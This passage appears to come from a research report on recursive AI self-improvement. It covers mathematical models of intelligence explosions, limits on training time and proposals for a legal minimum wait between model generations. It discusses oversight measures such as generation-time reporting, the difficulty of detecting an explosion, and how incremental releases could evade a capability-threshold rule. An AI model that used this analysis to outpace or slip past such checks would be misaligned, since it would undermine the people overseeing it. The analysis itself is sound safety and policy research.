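doubling time = generation time / log₂(growth factor per generation)

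A loop that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Doubling time can therefore fall towards zero without a singularity if each loop multiplies capability by more than the last, as in the earlier example of an AI that squares its capability every year. Growth rates can also keep rising without a singularity. If capability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third, and so on, it rises about 310-fold in a year. It remains finite at every later date, though many people would expect such a curve to reach infinity.

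### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The idea of a shrinking generation time is much older than Ord's theorem. The speed explosion that Chalmers described, in which faster processors make their designers faster, comes from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halves about every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the next halving would take only two years.

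Ord simplifies this to Chalmers's four-year case, in which the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The model meets both of Ord's conditions, so it reaches infinity even when he counts the steps.

Solomonoff's own equations also include money. The key quantity is the amount of artificial research capacity that a year's spending buys at the starting price, measured as a share of the human computer science community. He calculated that if a year's spending bought the equivalent of the whole community, the number of artificial researchers would become infinite after 4.6 years. This would take about 11 years if the spending bought a tenth of the community, and 21.5 years if it bought a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from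 falling prices.

He did not believe the predicted infinity and took it as a sign that the equations would fail first. He thought their weak point was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling steadily, because that fall had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. He forecast instead that research capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

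In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec examined how strongly knowledge must increase computer speed to produce a singularity. He supposed that computers produce all new knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, which makes growth infinite in a finite time. He then decided that this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Growth is only exponential if speed rises in proportion to knowledge, but it again becomes infinite in a finite time if speed rises with the square of knowledge.

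Ord's theorem shows why a boundary separates these two cases. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on times as long as the first, and the total time is infinite. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, they take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on times as long, and the total time for infinitely many generations is only about 1.64 times the length of the first.

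In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec looked for the exact boundary between continuous equations that produce a singularity and those that do not. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives double-exponential growth, which is finite on every date. Squaring the bracket produces a singularity, and if x starts at 1, it becomes infinite at time 1. Multiplying the original right-hand side by the logarithm of a logarithm instead gives faster growth without a singularity, and further factors of this kind can be added indefinitely, each bringing the equation closer to the boundary. Ord found that generation times have a boundary of exactly the same form. But only a narrow range of continuous equations gives super-exponential growth without a singularity. When growth happens in steps, growth of this kind is the result unless the generation time can keep shrinking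 towards zero.

### A worked case, with and without a floor

Suppose the first generation takes 90 days, each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, and capability doubles with each generation. The generations last 90, 72, 57.6 days and so on. These times add up to 90/0.2, or 450 days, so capability becomes infinite on day 450.

Now suppose that every generation must take at least 10 days. This floor does not affect the first ten generations, which take about 402 days in total and raise capability 1,024-fold. The eleventh would have taken 9.7 days, but it and every later generation take 10, so capability then doubles every 10 days. The table compares this case with a 30-day floor and with generations that always take 90 days. Capability starts at 1 and rises only when a generation is complete.

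| Day | Always 90 days | 30-day floor | 10-day floor | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 16 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 402 | 16 | 256 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 450 | 32 | 512 | 16,384 | infinite |
| 730 | 256 | 524,288 | about 4.4 trillion | no value |

With a 10-day floor on generation time, capability no longer becomes infinite, but it still rises about 34-billion-fold in the second year. In practice, how long the floor is matters more than whether there is one. By day 730, capability is about eight million times higher with a 10-day floor than with a 30-day one.

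Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each generation takes. The loops that might contribute to recursive self-improvement (RSI) range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, to months for better pretraining, to seconds for a change to the program around a model. He expects that AI could shorten any of them substantially, but only down to some minimum. The shortest loops don't remove this limit, because they improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An AI that keeps rewriting the program around itself, with its weights fixed, would probably soon run out of useful changes.

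If each generation improves capability by a fixed proportion, as in the worked case, Ord expects an explosion to go through these phases:

- **Phase 0:** People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. Growth is super-exponential.
- **Phase 2:** The generation time is close to its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine pace.
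- **Phase 3:** Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off, so the later part of the curve looks like an S-curve.

In the worked case with a 10-day floor, phase 1 lasts 402 days. A different rule for the gains would change phase 2. Capability would rise in a straight line if each generation added a fixed amount, while growth would stay super-exponential even at the floor if the proportional gains kept growing.

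The ceiling in phase 3 could be well below the limits of intelligence. Silicon chips or neural networks might reach their own limits first, or the AI might lack data on skills that people rarely write down. Ord complains that discussions of RSI sometimes assume that an explosion ends only at near-perfect rationality. If the ceiling depends on the chips, methods and data available, two explosions could end at different levels.

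### Would retraining stop a software explosion?

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Tom Davidson concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it. He was responding to critics of a software intelligence explosion, who often point out that companies take months to train a leading model from scratch. He described the note as rough and its conclusions as tentative.

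He starts with how quickly software progress would accelerate if training took no time. He estimates that once AI does all the research, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

With retraining, each generation has two steps, improving the software and training the new model. Doubling the overall pace means halving the time each step takes. Five software doublings halve the research time. The company can then use a sixth doubling, in training efficiency, to train an equally capable model with half the computing, which takes half the time on the same chips. So the pace doubles after six software doublings instead of five.

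Retraining has a small effect in this central case. If the first software doubling takes a month, the doublings reach infinity after 7.7 months when five are needed to double the pace and after 9.2 months when six are, a delay of about 19 per cent. Retraining matters more when the feedback is very strong. If a single doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number needed to two, and the doublings would reach infinity after 3.4 months instead of 2.

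This is consistent with Ord's theorem. The calculation reaches infinity because training runs keep halving in length, which meets the Zeno condition. If training runs stopped getting shorter, a company could use efficiency gains only to make models more capable. Progress could still be very fast but would no longer be singular.

Davidson also built two toy models in a spreadsheet. Both start when a company has just finished a 100-day training run that produced an AI able to do all AI research. At that point, software is improving about ten times as fast as it was in 2025. In one model, AI applies each better algorithm immediately, without retraining. In the other, half of the computing goes to research and half to continually retraining the AI. With his main settings, software reaches infinity after about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. He then repeated the calculation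 with a first training run of 30 days instead of 100.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months to infinity, no retraining | With retraining, 30-day first run | With retraining, 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The bottom row also assumes a faster start, with an initial doubling time of about half a month. Davidson's captions define N, the number in the row labels, in two ways. In one, N is the number of times software must double before the pace of improvement doubles. In the other, it is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Under the second definition, a larger N would mean better returns and software reaching infinity sooner, but in both of his tables it reaches infinity later when N is larger. Only the first definition, which the table above uses, fits his results.

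Retraining adds about 20 per cent to the time in the theoretical analysis but multiplies it two- or threefold in the toy models, mainly because Davidson makes different assumptions about the period before full automation. In the theoretical analysis, AI takes over research gradually, and companies shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. By the time software improves ten times as fast, a 100-day run has shrunk to 10 days. In the toy models, full automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. The 30-day results lie between the two, which fits this explanation. Some of the extra time may also arise because giving half the computing to retraining in the toy model leaves less for research.

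The theoretical analysis assumes that a company finishes improving its software before it starts training. In practice, researchers keep finding improvements while a model trains, so this assumption probably exaggerates the delay. Davidson also assumes that halving the computation in a training run halves its length, whatever the run's size. He acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if this is wrong.

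The economist Philip Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that many computations in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but they don't shorten a chain of steps that have to happen in order. Shortening that chain takes new technology, such as faster chips.

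Trammell makes the same point about research in general. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers joined the team, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement before moving on to the next. He calls the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at the same time "parallelization technology". If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard growth models still hold. If it improves more slowly, the explosion may be slower, or automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their records instantly, but he expects this to bring a single large gain, with a limit. He still thinks that automating research will probably produce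 a technological explosion.

About four months after the retraining note, Davidson added the same correction to the simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The chance of more than three years' progress in one year was 57 per cent with retraining and 56 per cent without it. For ten years' progress, the figures were 19 and 17 per cent. Retraining appears to make very fast progress slightly more likely, but the model is too rough for such small differences to mean much. In the corrected simulation, companies give up some capability to shorten training when progress is speeding up, and can train for longer to get more capable models when it is slowing down. Training runs have no minimum length.

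Although Ord and Davidson reach different conclusions, both accept that training time matters, that AI could shorten it, and that real progress would hit some limit before infinity. Davidson examines how much retraining delays an explosion while runs are still getting shorter, and Ord examines what happens when they can't get any shorter. They differ most clearly over improvements that need no new pretraining, such as better post-training or more efficient ways of running a model. Davidson thinks these could allow a very fast explosion even if training from scratch stays slow. Ord expects quick changes of this kind to run out soon if the rest of the system stays the same.

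### Continuous equations with a delay

A continuous equation can also include a delay, so that the pace of research depends on the AI that existed some time earlier. Ord writes this as dA/dt = f(A(t − T)), where T is the delay. With a fixed delay, the equation allows super-exponential growth but no singularity, as in the stepwise model. It produces a singularity again if the delay shrinks quickly enough.

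Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, proved the result for the growth equation that Forethought and others use. In their illustrative example, the exponent is 1.39. With no delay, software that initially doubles about every four and a half months would become infinitely good after roughly 17 months. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents this and makes growth double-exponential in the long run. With their values, the total number of doublings then rises by about 39 per cent over each delay, so software that has doubled ten times will have doubled about fourteen times one delay later. A shorter delay makes growth faster, but it remains double-exponential.

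In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences uses a delay to study when feedback starts to amplify itself. He models the pace of progress as the product of a baseline pace, a factor that falls as research gets harder, and a boost from the AI that existed one delay earlier. From this he derives a reproduction number, R, much like the one for an epidemic, which measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which research gets harder. A small extra gain in capability leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, but the effect fades if R is below 1.

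More chips or money can speed up this process only to a certain point. As research gets faster, the growth rate of an extra gain approaches a maximum:

maximum growth rate = ln(R) / delay

An extra gain can therefore grow at most R-fold in each delay. If R is 2 and the delay is half a year, the gain can at most double every six months, however many experiments the company runs. To go faster, the company has to strengthen the feedback or shorten the cycle.

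Change can still be extremely fast in Burtsev's scenarios, which assume that a new AI takes half a year to start contributing to research. Without feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach human-level general intelligence and another 72 to reach superintelligence. With the strongest feedback he tried, it reaches human level after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than six months later. That is shorter than the delay, so superintelligence arrives before the first human-level AI has contributed to research, and weaker AI does all the research that leads to it.

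These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour and placed human level and superintelligence at 50 and 80 per cent of the way to an assumed limit. Near the limit, research gets so hard that R falls below 1 again, so self-amplification is temporary in every scenario where it occurs. A new approach to AI could raise the limit and start another round.

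### What measurements can detect

Companies and regulators would like to know early whether an explosion has begun, but Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth unless someone already knows the form of the equation. Whether the generation times add up to a finite total depends on the whole series, including generations nobody has built yet.

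In the worked case, the process with a 10-day floor and the one with no floor are identical until day 402. With a 30-day floor, the process first differs in the sixth generation, which takes 30 days instead of 29.5. No real measurement of AI development is precise enough to detect that difference. Slow growth now also doesn't rule out much faster growth later.

Ord still counts increasing returns as evidence for an explosion and diminishing returns as evidence against one, but he considers this evidence limited. He also recommends looking at how the returns are changing and how quickly and how far companies can cut the generation time.

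Even distinguishing acceleration from steady exponential growth takes a while. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement as soon as it arrives and knows how often improvements came at the start. If each improvement makes the software 10 per cent better and the exponent is again 1.39, their formula implies that the observer needs to see about 29 improvements to limit the chance of mistaking either kind of growth for the other to 5 per cent. By then the software is about 16 times as good. Real observers would need longer because they see only papers, product releases and incomplete records. Burtsev similarly finds that when R has only just passed 1, the result looks like an ordinary speed-up.

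*When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also concludes that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It recommends collecting data more systematically on how far AI has automated AI research, and adopting transparency measures to make such data available.

Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. Separate figures would be useful because a company may update a model's skills every few weeks while its pretraining cycle takes much longer. Successive reports could show whether the generation time is still falling or has levelled off near a minimum. Companies would also have to report how much each generation improved, since a short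 cycle with tiny gains may matter less than a long one with large gains.

RSI could be dangerous even without a singularity. Ord considers a case in which AI speeds up progress tenfold but doesn't change the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace, so capability that would otherwise double every year would instead grow about 1,000-fold. Safety research, company decisions and public understanding would have far less time to keep up. Larger jumps between models would also give society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals would have a much bigger lead in capability.

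## How long training takes and how far it can be shortened

People who argue that retraining would hold back an intelligence explosion usually assume that a training run takes about three months. Companies have chosen runs of roughly that length mostly for economic reasons. Some training steps can't start until earlier ones finish, which sets a technical minimum, but for the largest runs with published details that minimum is probably closer to days than to months.

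### Training runs and release dates

The leading American companies seldom publish how long their training runs take, so the most reliable figures come from companies that release their weights. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model (2024) took 30.8 million chip-hours, or about eleven weeks on the roughly 16,000 chips it used. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that pretraining its V3 model took less than two months on 2,048 chips. Forethought's March 2025 estimate for a leading model is only a little longer, at three months.

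The largest training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI studied 38 language models, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out, and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. For notable AI models of all kinds, the factor was 1.2 a year since 2010. A longer run gets more computation out of the same chips, and Epoch attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Companies were using the extra time to make bigger models rather than trying to save time, so these figures are weak evidence of how short a run could be.

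In March 2025, Forethought put the gap between one frontier model and the next at one to two years, but release dates are much closer together. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counted flagship releases from seven AI companies and found that the average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 days in 2025. With seven companies, a release every 14 or 15 days means each company releases a flagship about every three and a half months. The 23 releases in the first half of 2026 average one per company about every eight weeks.

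A Chinese news article, 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), reports that Anthropic's average gap between model releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second half, up to late September. The article's dates show a steadier pace within the Opus line, where Claude Opus 5 came out 57 days after Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after Opus 5. Most of the apparent speed-up came from releasing more kinds of model, though two gaps are too few to establish a trend.

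None of these gaps is a generation time. If three teams on staggered schedules each take six months to make a model, their company can release one every two months. The gap can also overstate the generation time. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement, and the company's researchers may be using the model during that time.

### Why companies don't train for longer

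Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, treated the length of a run as an economic choice. A company with a fixed budget and deadline has to decide when to buy its chips and start. If it waits, it gets better chips and better methods, but less time to use them. Starting a 50-week run one week later costs 2 per cent of the training time, so the delay is worthwhile if chips and methods together improve by more than 2 per cent a week. The best length is where the two effects balance:

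length of run in years = 1/g

Here g is the continuous yearly growth rate of whatever improves while the company waits. On the 2022 figures, the best length for a training run was 3.6 years if only chips improved, 1.2 years if algorithms improved too, and six and a half months if budgets also grew.

Epoch AI has since updated the calculation for chips and algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chips give 1.35 times as much computing per dollar, g is 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.4, and the longest sensible run is 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in those rates, the range is 6 to 14 months. Epoch estimates that if past trends continue, the longest runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

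The formula gives a maximum, and there are good reasons to stop well short of it. Chips break down during long runs, and companies don't want to commit a large share of their chips to a recipe that may turn out to be a mistake. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of finishing early, which matters a great deal to a company whose rivals release a new model every two months.

If AI speeds up research, the same formula predicts shorter runs. If algorithms improved ten times as fast as in Epoch's figures, g would rise to 11.3 and the longest sensible run would fall to about 32 days. If they improved a hundred times as fast, it would fall to about three days. A company would have to shorten its runs, because a model that took three months to train would be badly out of date before it was finished. The current length of training runs is therefore a poor guide to their length during an intelligence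 explosion.

This reasoning counts only total computation and assumes that a company can do it as fast as it likes. Sevilla and colleagues make the assumption explicit for companies that rent chips. They think these companies have a strong incentive to wait until near the deadline and then train very briefly on far more chips. How much a company can shorten training this way depends on how much of the work has to happen in order.

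### Bigger batches and their limit

In pretraining, the chips process a batch of text before each update to the weights. Each update has to wait for the previous one, because its calculation starts from the new weights. With more chips, a company can process a larger batch in the same time. A larger batch gives a more accurate update, so the run needs fewer updates, but beyond a certain batch size this no longer helps much.

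Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues, then at OpenAI, worked out where that point lies in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). Each example gives a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to move the weights. While the noise is large, averaging over twice as many examples makes each update almost twice as useful. Once the average is accurate, more examples mostly confirm what the chips have already calculated. In their model, an update with batch size B makes 1/(1 + B_crit/B) as much progress as an update with no noise at all. B_crit is the critical batch size. The number of updates (steps) and the number of examples that a run needs are then:

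steps = S_min(1 + B_crit/B)

examples = E_min(1 + B/B_crit)

S_min is the number of steps training takes with an unlimited batch, and E_min is the number of examples it takes with a very small batch. The second equation follows from the first because the number of examples is the number of steps times B, and E_min equals S_min times B_crit.

| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
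|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times critical | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 times critical | 1.01 | 101 |

Suppose a run at the critical batch size takes 100 days, and the company multiplies both the batch and the number of chips by ten. The number of steps falls by 45 per cent, so the run takes 55 days. The chips process 5.5 times as much data, and the computing bill rises by the same factor. Even an unlimited number of chips used this way could not bring the run below 50 days. A run that starts at a tenth of the critical size could in principle be cut to one-eleventh of its length.

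The critical batch size differs between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues noted that useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of images in image recognition to millions of examples for an AI playing the video game Dota 2. They also found that the critical size grows during a run as the model improves. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), William Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI measured this growth directly in language models. The critical size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size grew, they trained a model with a billion weights to a slightly better result in 43 per cent fewer steps.

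Larger training runs can use larger batches, but batch size can't grow in proportion to the data. Shane Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras found in *Power Lines* (2025) that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data and does not depend on the size of the model. By that rule, a run with a hundred times the data can use batches ten times as large, so it still needs ten times as many steps. The minimum training time therefore rises as companies train on more data.

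Better training algorithms can lower the number of training steps. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) reports that Muon, a newer rule for updating the weights, wastes less data than the standard rule when batches are very large. Moonshot, a Chinese company, used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2 (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens in batches of 67 million, or about 230,000 steps. Meta had trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on almost the same amount of text with a schedule of 1.2 million steps. The models differ in size and design, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that the number of steps for a given amount of text can differ fivefold between leading open models.

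### The time each update takes

A company can also finish each update sooner by dividing the same batch among more chips. The speedup is limited by latency, the unavoidable delay in passing data between chips and starting each calculation. Each layer of a language model needs the output of the one before, so the calculation for every update has to pass through all the layers in order and then back again.

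Meta's run averaged between five and six seconds per step. The model has 126 layers. If each layer needed at least 100 microseconds in each direction (a round number chosen for illustration), a step would take at least about 25 milliseconds, and the run's 1.2 million steps would take at least about eight and a half hours. The actual run took eleven weeks, more than 200 times as long, so latency explains very little of its length in this example.

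No company could get down to that figure. It would need more than 200 times as many chips, each doing a tiny share of the work, and the chips would spend most of their time exchanging data. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph modelled this problem in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). They estimated that in a three-month run, moving data would begin to waste a significant share of the chips' capacity above about 10²⁸ operations, roughly a hundred times the largest run at the time, and that above about 10³¹ the run would be impossible however much capacity was wasted. Larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, would raise both limits.

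A shorter deadline lowers these limits, because the same data has to move in less time. A company might therefore repeat today's training runs in days but still need months for a run that uses a thousand times as much computation. An intelligence explosion that depended on ever larger pretraining runs would be constrained by the minimum training time sooner than one in which better algorithms kept the runs small.

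### Reinforcement learning and experiments

Reinforcement learning adds a delay that pretraining doesn't have, because the model has to attempt a task before a grader can score it. Suppose each attempt takes eight hours and training needs 500 updates, each based on attempts by the latest version of the model. Training then takes 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months. Running ten thousand attempts at once makes each update more accurate but doesn't shorten the training, because each attempt still takes eight hours.

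The usual way of describing tasks exaggerates this problem. An "eight-hour task" is one that takes a skilled person eight hours, and an AI may finish it in much less. At ten times human speed, the same training takes 17 days. The company can start new attempts before the slowest ones finish, if it accepts that some training data comes from slightly outdated weights. Or it can train mostly on short tasks and hope the skills carry over to long ones.

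None of this helps when the time is spent on something other than the model's own thinking, as in AI research. To learn from experience which training methods work, a model has to try them, and each trial is itself a training run that may last hours or days. Researchers, human or AI, face the same delay when they need the result of one experiment to design the next.

A company with plenty of chips can shorten such a chain by running experiments before it knows which ones it will need. Suppose an idea takes ten experiments in a row, each lasting a week and each with two possible results that lead to different next experiments. Done in order, they take ten weeks. The company could finish in one week by running every possible experiment at once, but that would take 1,023 experiments instead of 10. Running two stages at a time is far more reasonable, since it takes five weeks and 15 experiments.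 Running experiments ahead like this works only if the researchers can foresee the possible results, and it uses extra chips at the point where, according to many growth models, chips will be scarce.

### Testing, data and chips

Testing takes as long as people decide it should. A company that worries about a new model may test it for weeks before letting anyone use it, while a company in a hurry may use it for research the day training ends. Public release usually needs more testing than internal use, but only the delay before internal use lengthens the feedback loop.

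*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models the human part of this work. If a fixed share of the decisions in a task is too new for the AI to handle alone, human effort rises in proportion to the size of the task, however good the AI is at the rest. In simulations with 30 per cent of decisions new to the AI, a more capable AI that could correct its own mistakes cut human effort per decision by more than half, but doubling the task still doubled the effort. Liang acknowledges that this proportional relationship follows almost directly from the assumptions. The assumption of a fixed share may not hold under RSI, which would tend to shrink the share of decisions that need a person.

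Collecting training data is harder to speed up. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI-governance organisation GovAI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI research draws on many unwritten skills, such as judging which ideas are promising or running a huge cluster of chips. He imagines every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that a company would need months of such recordings at first, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that many such small delays would stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends on scarce experts. For example, only a limited number of top specialists are available to hire for tasks that teach models to resist malicious instructions.

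Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts part of this. Companies now improve their data largely through human skill, for example by selecting good text from the internet or paying professionals to demonstrate their work. Once AI is better than the best people, it has to create better examples than any that exist, which is harder. Today's models can also work with the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. The next AI may be worse at working with a design that an AI invented last week, because it has no such literature to learn from.

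Forethought argues that these handicaps slow every step by about the same proportion, so steps that were getting shorter will keep getting shorter. If each generation in the earlier worked case took 50 per cent longer, the whole series would take 675 days instead of 450 and would still accelerate. The argument depends on the handicap staying the same. Each generation in the worked case took 20 per cent less time than the last, so a handicap that grew by 25 per cent per generation would cancel the acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to expect a one-time slowdown, among them that reinforcement learning already produces data better than people could write, but no one has measurements from beyond the human level.

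Reed's example of TSMC is strongest for the chip loops, where much of the knowledge is in factories that AI companies don't own. A software explosion doesn't require new chips. But faster links between chips are one of the few ways to reduce latency, so a company that reached the latency limit might still have to wait months or years for new hardware.

### Ways round a long run

A company can use better algorithms to train models faster instead of making them more capable. Cutting a training run from 90 days to one requires a 90-fold gain in training efficiency, or six and a half doublings. Such a gain is probably possible. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) roughly estimate that software could become about ten trillion times as efficient before it reached physical limits. That is thirteen factors of ten, and a 90-fold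 gain would use up only about two of them.

Not every gain in efficiency saves time, however. If an algorithm learns the same amount from half as many examples, training takes half as many steps, as long as the batch size stays the same. Halving the calculation in each step saves time only until latency determines how long the step takes. Better code for the chips has the same limit. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, has found code that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models, but only by about 1 per cent.

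Smaller models are quicker to train, and a company can use its largest model to write training material for them. Companies already use small models for most experiments. A research AI doesn't need to know everything a general assistant knows, so it might be good enough at a fraction of the size of the best public model. But a small model trained on a larger one's output mainly gains abilities the larger one already has, so this helps more with running many AI researchers at low cost than with producing a more capable one.

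Another option is to keep training the same weights as the design changes. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, its Dota-playing system, which trained for about ten months in 2018 and 2019 while staff repeatedly changed the game, the network and the code. They developed a technique they called "surgery" to carry the old weights into each new design, which saved them from starting again after every change. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Christopher Berner and colleagues, reports that a second agent, trained from scratch with the final design, took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and beat the original in 98 per cent of games.

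AI companies' own records provide the best evidence that AI can improve a great deal without new pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the pretraining loss of seven models alongside an index of overall ability that Anthropic calculates.

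| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's models improved by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. This shows that the gain came from something other than better pretraining, though equal losses don't prove that two models share the same pretrained weights. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, yet o3 beat it by 12 points. (Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so losses can't be compared between the two companies.) The 22-point gain was also large by the standards of the time.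 On a similar index, Epoch AI found that the best models improved by 14 points a year once companies began to train models to reason at length, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

This is evidence against equating the generation time with the length of a pretraining run, but it does not show that post-training alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Reasoning models came from a new method, and the first large gains from a new method may be the easiest. Anthropic was still planning a new pretraining run at the end of 2026, so it evidently doesn't think better post-training is enough.

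Some changes are even quicker and can take effect within hours. These include better prompts, better tools and storing the weights at lower precision so that more copies fit on the same chips. Davidson and Ord disagree about how much such changes could achieve, and nobody has measured it.

### A minimum set by law

Governments could set a minimum length for training cycles if engineering limits don't keep them comfortably long. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive and one of McCandlish's co-authors in 2018, proposed this in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for a law on frontier AI, including a speed limit to prevent "full" RSI, in which AI builds its successor, which builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. A company that had trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before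 using it to make future models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make it much longer.

A fixed wait is useful because it slows progress only a little now but would slow it more if AI shortened each generation. Suppose all progress stops during a 60-day wait. If a generation otherwise takes 180 days, the wait makes it a third longer. If AI has cut the generation to 30 days, the wait triples it, and at three days the wait makes it 21 times as long. The wait would also guarantee a minimum generation time for the models it covers, which rules out singular growth through them.

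In practice, progress would continue during the wait, because the company could keep using the previous model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. He assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. In the median result, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that both estimates are very uncertain. The delays are small for a rule that would apply to every new model, and he recommends a longer wait.

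As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time. Lifland's model predicts that keeping to 14 days throughout an intelligence explosion would delay automated AI research by about two weeks and automated white-collar work by four. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the length. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of RSI from its most dangerous stage. Six waits would add up to only 12 weeks, even if all work stopped during them.

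Anthropic also postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Lifland's model predicts that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The predicted delay is short because other research continues in the meantime, and a run that starts later can use the results. Sevilla and colleagues' formula relies on the same effect.

The legal minimum wait would be only as effective as its definition of "significantly greater capabilities". A company could introduce many small improvements, none large enough to trigger the wait, and reach the same capabilities as soon as it would have without the rule. Better prompts, tools and surrounding programs pose the same problem, because they can make an old model much more useful for research without creating a new one.

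## Experiments with programs that improve themselves

Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments in which an AI repeatedly makes a change, tests it and keeps it if it helps. In some, the AI edits the program around a model whose weights stay fixed, so the results can show how much an AI gains from better tools and instructions alone. In others, it speeds up training code or trains a new set of weights.

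### Rewriting the program around a fixed model

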